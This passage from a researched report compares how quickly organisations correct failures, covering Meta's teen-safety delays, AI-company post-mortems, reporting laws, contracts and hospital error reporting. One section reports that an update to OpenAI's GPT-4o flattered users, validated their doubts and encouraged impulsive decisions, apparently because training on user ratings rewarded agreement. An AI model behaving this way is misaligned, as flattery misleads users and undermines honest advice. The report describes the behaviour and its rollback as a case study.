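| September 2024 | Meta starts to make teenagers' accounts private automatically |

The last date comes from the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, one of five senators who wrote to Zuckerberg to ask why the change had taken so long. That date is about five years after the researcher's recommendation and six years after Rosen's email.

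The brief attributes the 2020 decisions to Meta's leadership but does not name one person. The growth team estimated that with private accounts Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year, and later that it would have 2.2% fewer daily teenage users after five years. The policy, legal, communications, privacy and well-being teams all favoured launching in August 2020, so the dispute was not over whose job it was.

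Meta had also estimated that private accounts would prevent 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day in direct messages. The brief multiplies this by 365 to get 1.9 billion unwanted interactions "between adults and minors" during a year of delay, but the estimate does not establish that every interaction involved an adult. One employee wrote that the version Meta launched in 2021 had "no detectable benefit on integrity metrics". This may be because it left out existing users and anyone who lied about their age.

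The limits Meta announced in March 2021 also had gaps. They did not cover people whose age Meta could not predict, and they let through messages from senders who gave no age. Staff discovered almost a year later that the correction did not fully work.

### Other changes for teenagers, and the 2026 trials

Two more proposals followed a similar course. In 2019 Instagram announced a test that hid the number of likes on posts, because its researchers had linked like counts to users feeling worse about themselves. Hiding the counts cut advertising revenue by 1% and time spent by 0.29%. Zuckerberg was not convinced that a full launch would be positive, and in 2021 Meta released the feature as an option, which only 0.72% of users chose.

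In October 2019 Meta temporarily banned filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, then consulted 18 experts, most of whom recommended keeping a ban. Staff warned that a ban could send users to competitors. Zuckerberg lifted it in May 2020, although Instagram would not promote the filters. Meta had mitigated the harm quickly and then reversed its decision, as the British police chiefs did with their threshold. Meta shut down all third-party filters in January 2025, according to Newsday.

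Two juries ruled against Meta in March 2026. One found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become hooked on their services as a child. Another, in New Mexico, ordered Meta to pay $375 million for endangering children (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In August, four states put Meta on trial in Oakland, California. Meta's lawyer told the jury that the company was sensitive to the risks to teenagers, tried to address them and did not deceive the public (Michigan Public's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta*, 2026). In an earlier case, Rosen had said it would be unfair to claim that Meta had starved Instagram's safety team of resources (Bloomberg Law's *Instagram Suggested ‘Groomers’ Connect With Minors, FTC Says*).

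Part of the Oakland trial concerned Take a Break, a reminder to close Instagram after a set time. Teenagers at first had to turn it on themselves. The school districts' brief puts its use at 0.45%, and Mosseri accepted in court that use had been in the low single digits before Instagram turned the feature on by default. "Most teens didn't want it," he said, according to The Jerusalem Post. Michigan Public reports that he also wished Meta had fixed the feature sooner. According to the brief, use was low because few users ever look for such settings. Meta's own research had found the tools hard to find, so low use is weak evidence that teenagers did not want them.

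The states also showed the jury a 2023 chat in which Instagram employees complained that company lawyers had removed critical safety information from material going to Mosseri, according to MLex (2026). If the complaint is accurate, the person with the power to act did not always get the full warning, even in a company with a clear chain of command. Missing information can't explain the 2020 decisions, because leaders had the recommendations of all six teams.

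Meta settled with 47 states on 26 August 2026, about a week into the trial, subject to court approval. It agreed to pay about $17 billion over ten years (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). It also agreed to hide like counts on minors' posts, ban cosmetic-surgery filters for minors and offer young users a feed without algorithmic personalisation (WNYC, *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*). Meta had considered the first two changes in 2019 and had long been able to show posts in chronological order.

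The payment is $1.7 billion a year, about 0.85% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Meta's test had suggested that hiding likes would cost 1% of advertising revenue, so even this large settlement costs Meta roughly as much each year as one of the changes its staff had proposed. Meta now has to make the changes as well. About 30% of the money depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar protections and paying as much themselves, which partly addresses Meta's earlier worry that teenagers would leave for a rival with fewer restrictions.

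### GPT-4o's flattery

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes these steps and what had gone wrong before the release.

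Before OpenAI launched the update, some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, though none of them named sycophancy. The automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could stop a release, and it gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions when it decided to launch.

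The cause resembled Facebook's. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward sycophancy because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

OpenAI had little to lose by reversing the launch, because the old version was available and users had complained publicly about the new one. OpenAI does not say who made the launch decision. By the definitions used here, the reversal was a mitigation. OpenAI was still working to understand the cause on 2 May, and it gives no date for a correction. It promised to let concerns about behaviour block future launches even when user tests look good.

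### Anthropic's faults in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic has published two post-mortems (accounts of what failed and why) on a total of six problems:

| Problem | Introduced | Fixed or reversed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 30 |
| Stray characters appeared in answers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September 2025 | 8 |
| Software sometimes dropped the most likely next word | 25 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 for the first model | 10 |
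| Claude Code reasoned less by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 34 |
| Claude Code kept losing its earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 15 |
| An instruction to be brief made coding worse | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 4 |

The intervals start when each problem began, so they are longer than the time from the first failure report. They also leave out some later repairs, such as a change to one older model on 12 September 2025.

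In the first case, servers meant for very long conversations received some ordinary requests. The fault affected 0.8% of requests to one model until 29 August, when a routine change to how Anthropic spread its traffic raised the share to a peak of 16%. Complaints jumped that day. According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), staff did not immediately connect the complaints with the traffic change because they had no clear way to link user reports to recent infrastructure changes. They corrected the routing six days after the traffic change.

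The three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the reports seemed to contradict one another. Anthropic's tests also missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, a restriction Anthropic accepts to protect its users. Anthropic's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), credits detailed user reports with helping to isolate the faults.

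The dropped-word fault also shows how a workaround can hide a problem. In December 2024 engineers added one for a similar symptom. They removed it in August 2025 because they thought they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a deeper error in the compiler, the program that translates code for Google's TPU chips. Anthropic did not own the whole system, but it could still act alone by switching to a slightly slower calculation that avoided the error while it worked with the compiler's engineers on a proper fix.

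Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers the 2026 problems with its programming agent. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first could not distinguish them from normal variation in feedback. Many staff were using different versions of the product than the public used. An unrelated change in how the program displayed reasoning also hid the lost-reasoning fault from most testing, even on public versions. Anthropic again credits users who sent specific, reproducible examples. According to InfoQ (2026), one outsider, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code straight away.

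The lost-reasoning fault lay where three parts of the system met, and it had passed several human and automated reviews. Anthropic later had its newest model review the faulty code, and the model found the fault when it was also given the related code from other parts of the system. Even when each part has a clear owner, a reviewer who sees only one part may have no way to notice a fault between parts.

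The reduced reasoning lasted longest. Anthropic had deliberately lowered the default to make Claude Code faster and to help users stay within their usage limits. When users complained, it first made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the lower default. Anthropic then changed the default back. This supports the argument that an optional setting reaches few of the people it could help, which also applies to Take a Break.

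### Cases that blur the contrast

The delays differ greatly between harms that helped a company's main measures and faults that hurt its product:

| Problem | What a change put at risk | Time until a change |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's MSI formula | Comments, shares and reactions | About 3 years, to wider tests |
| Public accounts for teenagers | Number of teenage users | About 6 years |
| Facebook's demotion fault | Nothing known | 4 to 5 months |
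| GPT-4o's flattery | Favourable ratings from users | 4 days from full release |
| Claude Code's lower default | Speed and usage limits | 34 days |
| Anthropic's other five problems | Little | 4 to 30 days |

The first two times start from an early warning inside the company, the third from when engineers noticed the fault, and the others from the release of the faulty version. These differences are too small to explain a gap between days and years.

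GPT-4o fits the pattern badly, because its flattery came from what OpenAI had trained it to do, and test users had liked it. But the update was only a few days old, and restoring the previous version was easy. Facebook could also have returned to its pre-2018 formula, but it had adopted MSI to stop a decline in comments and would have risked restarting that decline. Whether a company can reverse a change therefore depends on what it gained from the change as well as whether it kept the old version.

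Facebook's demotion fault is an exception, since it lasted for months although the company wanted to fix it. Facebook also changed its MSI formula for civic and health posts in spring 2020, after early tests showed that the change reduced false content. A company can thus change a harmful objective for a narrow set of topics, where doing so presumably reduces engagement less.

The comparison is also confounded because recommender harms are harder to establish than chatbot faults. An engineer can reproduce a stray Thai character in a chatbot's English answer, but nobody can observe how European politics would have developed without Facebook's ranking change. Meta still disputes how much harm social media does, and notes on its page about the teenage lawsuits that serious suicidal thoughts among Americans aged 12 to 17 fell from nearly 13% in 2021 to 10% in 2024 (Meta). National trends can't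 show whether Instagram harmed or helped anyone. Uncertainty about harm is a better excuse for Meta's delay over like counts than for its delay over private accounts, because Meta had estimated how many unwanted messages the private accounts change would stop.

The way these cases became public probably exaggerates the gap. OpenAI and Anthropic chose to write about problems they had already dealt with, whereas Meta's slowest cases came out through a leak and lawsuits. Meta must have fixed many faults quickly without public notice, and the chatbot companies may have slow cases that nobody has leaked. GPT-4o's sycophancy may be one. According to OpenAI's post-mortem, staff had discussed the risk "for a while" before April 2025, but the company added a test for it to its release process only after the update had failed.

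## Which assignments of responsibility shorten the time to correction

Mark Zuckerberg had the power to change Facebook's ranking formula but little reason to do so. The hypothetical hospital's "technology owner" wants the vendor's model fixed but has no way to change it. Naming a responsible person would not help in either case, because everyone already knows who that is.

Assigning responsibility for errors can change who receives error reports, what that person loses by waiting, or what that person may do without asking anyone else. It should shorten the time to correction only if it changes whichever of these was causing the delay.

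### On-call engineers and incident leads

Many companies that run software around the clock keep one engineer per team on call. When monitoring software detects a fault, it sends an alert to that engineer's phone. If the engineer doesn't acknowledge the alert within a few minutes, it goes to a named backup and then to a manager.

In the waiting game, where each person holds off in case someone else acts, putting one person on call leaves only one who could act, and everybody knows who it is. A backup who takes over after a set time addresses the main weakness of a sole owner, who may be ill or asleep. The evidence that this arrangement saves time is indirect. In Markey's study of chat rooms, group size made almost no difference to how quickly help came when a request named one person. Microsoft's incident studies don't compare teams with and without someone on call.

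On-call duty mostly shortens the time to mitigation. An engineer woken at night will usually restore the previous version and leave the repair for working hours, when it competes with other work. Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021) describes engineers with hundreds of tasks in their backlogs, where noise could hide an important warning. On-call duty also depends on alerts, and the hypothetical hospital model would trigger none unless somebody had set up software to compare its catch rates between groups of patients.

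Companies often appoint an incident lead for faults that cross team boundaries. The lead can call in engineers from any team and order a rollback without waiting for the teams to agree, but doesn't make the repair. The closest experimental evidence, from the AI-agent teams, suggests that a lead needs sole responsibility and the power to carry it out.

The lead can be a committee instead of one person, if the committee has the power to decide and everyone knows that the decision belongs to it. Waymo's Field Safety Committee filled this role in the school bus case.

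### Warnings that developers fixed or ignored

Facebook once named a person for each fault and got almost nothing in return. Its engineers had built Infer, a program that looks for likely crashes and other faults in code without running it. At first Infer checked the company's whole Android codebase every night and produced a list. The Infer team assigned 20 to 30 of the faults to the developers they thought best able to fix them. The team believed that fewer than 20% of the warnings were false alarms, but developers fixed almost none of the faults. (The team also gave the figure as 0%.)

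The team then had Infer comment on each proposed code change while its author was discussing it with reviewers. Developers fixed more than 70% of the faults reported this way, although neither the analysis nor its rate of false alarms had changed.

Facebook's developers gave the team two reasons. Switching to an unrelated problem takes time and mental effort, whereas an author whose code is under review already has it in mind. It is also hard to find the right person to fix an old fault, because whoever caused it may have left the company and nobody else may be working on that code.

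However, the two sets of warnings covered different faults. The nightly list included faults in old code that may have run for years without visible trouble, so developers may have had good reason to ignore some of them. The review comments covered only faults that a new change would introduce, and the author of a change was also under some pressure to satisfy a reviewer before it went in. The difference is too large to be due to chance, even with only 20 faults in the first group, but it's unclear how much of it came from timing, relevance or pressure.

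The figures also measure the share of faults fixed, not how many days the fixes took, and developers made the repairs behind the 70% figure before the code reached users. The figures are therefore better evidence about getting someone to accept a task than about correcting a deployed system. A hospital or vendor could copy the approach by testing what share of cases the model catches in each patient group whenever someone changes the model or its data, then reporting any drop to the person who made the change. But a model can also get worse because the patients have changed, and then there is no such person to notify.

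For security faults, Facebook combined this approach with on-call duty. A second program, Zoncolan, sends its warnings to the security engineer on call, who can comment on a code change before it is merged. Staff acted on more than 80% of Zoncolan's reports.

### Model owners in banks

US banks have had named owners for statistical models since at least 2011, when supervisors issued guidance known as SR 11-7. The guidance, as published by the bank regulator FDIC (2024), gives a model owner "ultimate accountability for model use and performance". Under the guidance, separate risk-control staff should have the authority to restrict a model's use and should report problems to managers with a plan for corrective action.

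This arrangement gives the power to limit a model's harm and the duty to correct the model to different people. A lending department that earns money from a model may want to keep using it during an investigation, so it makes sense for staff outside the department to be able to restrict its use.

The arrangement is weaker for models that a bank buys. SR 11-7 told banks to expect vendors to monitor and update their products. It also told banks to check how the models performed on their own customers and to have a contingency plan in case a vendor stopped supporting a model. But the bank may not have access to the vendor's code, and the vendor still has to make the correction. A "model owner" under SR 11-7 may therefore not be an owner in the sense used here.

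On 17 April 2026 the regulators replaced SR 11-7 with looser guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) calls it sound practice to identify the individuals responsible for key activities, but no longer sets out the role of a model owner with ultimate accountability. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices and violations of law. According to KPMG, the regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI models, including generative AI and AI agents.

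Neither document sets a specific deadline for correcting a model or offers evidence that named owners make correction faster. Banks may have that evidence, since SR 11-7 told them to document model problems and how they resolved them. A researcher could compare how quickly the same bank corrects equally difficult problems in its in-house and vendor models. Both kinds of model have a named owner, but probably only the in-house owner has the power to change the model, so a difference in speed would suggest how much that power matters.

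### Legal deadlines for reporting

Several new laws require companies to report a serious failure to the authorities by a deadline, but none sets a fixed number of days for correcting it.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline for reporting | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
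| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days, or less for the gravest incidents | Main high-risk duties postponed to December 2027 or later |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of connected products | 24 hours for a first warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice | Reporting duty in force since 11 September 2026 |

The two state laws cover only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and only a few kinds of incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone. The hypothetical hospital model would be far too small for either law to apply. Both laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

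The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the reporting period starts when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. A developer can't easily postpone learning of an incident, whereas a car manufacturer's reporting deadline starts only when it decides that there is a defect. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

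A developer can meet either deadline without fixing anything. The reporting forms must have fields for the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Neither law requires a field for who will correct the problem or by when. Developers may add information later but don't have to.

New York also requires each large developer to name a contact and two backups, whose stated duty is to receive official inquiries. An earlier bill from the New York State Senate would have made developers designate senior staff to ensure compliance, which is closer to ownership but still not a duty to correct a failure. The final law also leaves a large developer free to argue that another person, entity or factor was responsible for the harm. This preserves an ordinary legal defence but does not specify who has to act in the meantime.

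SB 53 has one rule that could push developers to correct problems faster. Large developers must let staff who manage the gravest risks report a danger anonymously, then update them every month on the investigation and any action taken. A manager could still do nothing, but would have to tell the employee so in each update. The developer's directors and officers must normally see these reports and responses every quarter.

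Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. The deadline is 15 days for most incidents, 10 for a death, and two for a widespread infringement or damage to critical infrastructure, according to AI CERTs. The provider must then investigate and take corrective measures, according to Latham & Watkins. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) lists timely corrective measures as one purpose of the reporting duty.

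Article 73's starting date is less clear. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that an amending law then postponed most of the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Those duties are in Chapter III of the Act. Because Article 73 is in a different chapter, it may already apply in principle but have little effect until the postponed duties start. The final guidance on Article 73 has not appeared, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

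The same amendment makes the EU's AI Office the sole supervisor of certain systems, including those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and the office will receive some of the incident reports (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). This should reduce misrouting between regulators, but not between a vendor and its customers.

The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report severe security incidents and security flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026) note in *Get Ready* that companies previously disclosed flaws mostly through voluntary arrangements. Manufacturers now file one notice through ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*, which passes it to the right authorities. The Act sets reporting deadlines at 24 hours, 72 hours and 14 days (itcko's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026)). For an exploited flaw, however, the 14 days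 begin only when a fix or workaround is available, so a manufacturer that takes a year to produce one can still file its final report on time.

The Act's broader duties start on 11 December 2027, according to *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026). They include dealing with flaws without delay, even in components that another company supplied. Under such a rule, a phone maker could not treat a flaw in its audio decoder as purely the supplier's problem.

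Early notice can lead to earlier correction if the authority then presses the company, as US vehicle regulators pressed Tesla. It is too early to know whether these laws have this effect, and the public records kept under them may never reveal it. California's annual reports, due from January 2027, will contain only anonymised and aggregated information about incidents.

### Contracts and liability

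Before a failure occurs, the hospital and its vendor could agree on who must correct it. Their contract could set separate deadlines for acknowledging a report, exchanging logs and patient records, mitigating the harm, and delivering a correction that passes an agreed test. A promise to respond within four hours is worth little by itself, because the vendor can keep it just by confirming that the report arrived.

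The contract also has to define what counts as a failure. The hypothetical vendor promised to catch 80% of deteriorating patients and did, so the hospital would have no claim. If the vendor had instead promised to catch at least 70% in every group of 100 or more patients, the 40% catch rate for rural patients would have broken the contract.

A penalty has to be large enough to change the vendor's decision. Let the correction cost c, let the failure already cost the vendor d a day, and let T be the number of days left in the contract. If the vendor cares only about these costs, it will make the correction when

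(d + penalty per day) × T > c

In the earlier example, c was 10 and d was 0.001. A penalty of about 0.0045 a day would be enough with five years left on the contract, but with 100 days left it would have to be about 0.1 a day, or 22 times as much. A fixed daily penalty therefore gets weaker as a contract nears its end, unless the vendor hopes for a renewal.

Liability law gives whoever must pay for harm a reason to prevent it, but doesn't necessarily require that party to repair the system. Legal scholars often recommend placing liability on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply. In the hospital example, that could mean the hospital for mitigation, which it can do most cheaply, and the vendor for repair, because only the vendor can change its software. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and can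 make a manufacturer liable for harm caused by the lack of a safety update that was within its control.

Making one party responsible is more effective than raising every party's liability. In the waiting game, a higher daily loss for everyone only shortens the delay, but giving one party the duty removes it if that party loses enough by waiting. No study discussed here has measured whether contracts or liability rules have this effect for AI systems. Meta's faster progress after its housing settlement is suggestive, but it is only one case.

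### How the assignments compare

| Assignment | What it changes | Stage shortened | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software that picks the team, such as a Scout | Routing | Triage | Time savings estimated from Azure's logs | Engineers may ignore its advice |
| Warning to the author during code review | Routing and timing | Accepting and making a repair | Over 70% of faults fixed, against almost none | Compares different faults and gives no times |
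| On-call engineer | Routing, usually authority | First response and mitigation | Markey's chat-room requests | No direct comparison of teams |
| Lead with power over the whole system | Authority | Mitigation and repair | Experiment on AI-agent teams | Little gain on a second job |
| Named model owner in a bank | Incentive, sometimes authority | Diagnosis and repair | None on speed | Often can't change a vendor's model |
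| Public disclosure deadline | Incentive | Vendor's repair | Higher daily chance of a patch once a flaw is public | Finders choose which flaws to publish |
| Manufacturer's recall duty | Incentive | Repair and delivery | Dated recall filings | Manufacturer can delay its decision |
| Legal duty to report | Incentive | Notice to the authorities | None on correction | Company can comply without a fix |
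| Contract that names who must fix | Incentive | Dispute over who pays | None on speed | Penalty may be too small |

This ranking reflects what researchers have been able to measure, and the most useful assignment could be one with little evidence. Companies log every transfer of a report between teams, so the evidence on routing comes from thousands of real incidents. Hospitals and vendors argue about contracts in private, and those arguments may cause longer delays than any misrouted report. The agent experiment has the best design but covers only single jobs.

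### When blame hides errors

Making one person clearly responsible could backfire if people respond by hiding their mistakes. In 1996 Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations, described a heart-surgery patient who had a bag of lidocaine hanging in place of heparin. At least six professionals had been responsible for the patient before an evening nurse noticed the error. Edmondson wanted to know why some hospital units catch such errors better than others.

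Edmondson's study, summarised in Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, covered eight units in two teaching hospitals. Over six months, investigators looked for drug errors in patients' charts, on daily visits and in confidential reports from staff. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient days, depending on the unit. Units whose staff rated the nurse manager's coaching more highly had more detected errors, with a correlation of 0.74 (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). Edmondson had expected well-led units to have fewer errors.

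Edmondson concluded that staff in those units were more willing to report errors. A second researcher, who had not seen the error rates, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes, and the ranking closely matched the error rates except for one unit. Coaching had a correlation of 0.79 with errors known only from voluntary reports, but 0.31 with errors that also appeared in the charts. According to Harvard Magazine, a nurse in a punitive unit told Edmondson about being made to feel "like a two-year-old who had been bad".

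Eight units are too few for precise estimates, and the difference between 0.79 and 0.31 could be due to chance. Edmondson acknowledges that the study can't separate errors made from errors detected, so the well-led units may have made more errors, fewer, or the same number. But if fear does suppress reports, it will distort measurements of time to correction that start at the report. Suppose that staff in a punitive hospital hide a failure for 90 days and the owner then corrects it in 20. In an open hospital, staff report the same failure after 5 days and the correction takes 40. Measured from the report, the punitive hospital appears twice as fast, although its patients faced the failure for 110 days instead of 45.

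Aviation deals with this by protecting people who report safety problems. Since 1976, American pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which removes their names. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend a pilot's licence, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within 10 days. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

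NASA can warn the aviation authorities and manufacturers about a hazard but can't order anyone to remove it. Protected reporting therefore helps people learn about failures, but someone else still needs the duty and power to correct them. An organization can protect the person who reports a failure and still hold a different person responsible for correcting it. A hospital could promise not to discipline a nurse who admits missing a patient, while still holding a manager to a deadline for dealing with the model. SB 53 similarly forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a danger to a colleague with the authority to correct it.

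When the owner is the first to discover a failure, a penalty for every late correction gives them a reason to call the fault expected behaviour, or to close the report before testing the repair. An organisation can reduce that temptation by penalising concealment and missed deadlines but not the original mistake, and by having someone other than the owner confirm that the correction works. Some delay has causes other than fear. Hospital staff often get around a problem with a quick fix and carry on, and *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003) argues that features of hospital work itself help cause failures and make them hard to learn from.

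### One failure handled in different ways

Suppose a nurse in the invented hospital reports that the vendor's model is missing patients from rural clinics. In one version, nobody is responsible for handling the problem. In the other, the hospital has assigned that responsibility to its chief nursing officer, who has the authority to restrict the model or switch it off. The contract requires both sides to exchange logs and records within seven days, and the vendor to deliver a tested correction within 60 days at its own expense. All the times below are invented.

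| Stage | No owner | Named owner, deadline and authority |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accepts the report | 21 days | 1 day |
| The two sides exchange logs and records | 45 days | 7 days |
| Engineers find the cause | 10 days | 10 days |
| The two sides agree who pays | 60 days | 0 days |
| The vendor changes the software | 20 days | 20 days |
| The hospital and vendor test it | 15 days | 15 days |
| Time to correction | 171 days | 53 days |

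Finding the cause, changing the software and testing it take 45 days under both arrangements. The rest is waiting, which falls from 126 days to 8 under the new arrangement. If the technical work took 345 days instead, the new arrangement would still save 118 days, but it would shorten the total time from 471 days to 353, a reduction of only 25% instead of 69%.

Without an owner, the governance committee waits for the diagnosis before it asks nurses to check rural patients by hand. The chief nursing officer orders the checks on the second day. At 60 missed rural patients a year, and assuming that the hand checks catch everyone, the parts of the arrangement would have these effects separately and together:

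| Arrangement | Hand checks begin | Correction complete | Rural patients missed before the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No owner | Day 76 | Day 171 | 12 |
| Named owner only | Day 56 | Day 151 | 9 |
| Owner with authority | Day 2 | Day 151 | Fewer than 1 |
| Owner with contract deadlines | Day 18 | Day 53 | 3 |
| Owner with both | Day 2 | Day 53 | Fewer than 1 |

Naming a responsible person saves 20 days on its own, because the report reaches someone sooner, but that person still faces the same vendor and the same committee. Authority prevents the most harm but doesn't make the correction any faster. The contract deadlines save far more time on the correction but leave patients at risk until the diagnosis is complete.

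Authority without a deadline would also leave nurses keeping up the extra checks for five months, and they might become less careful or stop. Meanwhile, the vendor would be under less pressure to fix the error, because the hospital's checks would be preventing harm that might have led to complaints.

Switching the model off completely would be a poor choice in this case. The model correctly identifies about 67 deteriorating patients a month across the hospital, and nurses would lose all of those alerts because of a fault that affects about five. The authority to switch it off could still be useful, because a vendor that knows the hospital can stop using its product has more reason to answer quickly.
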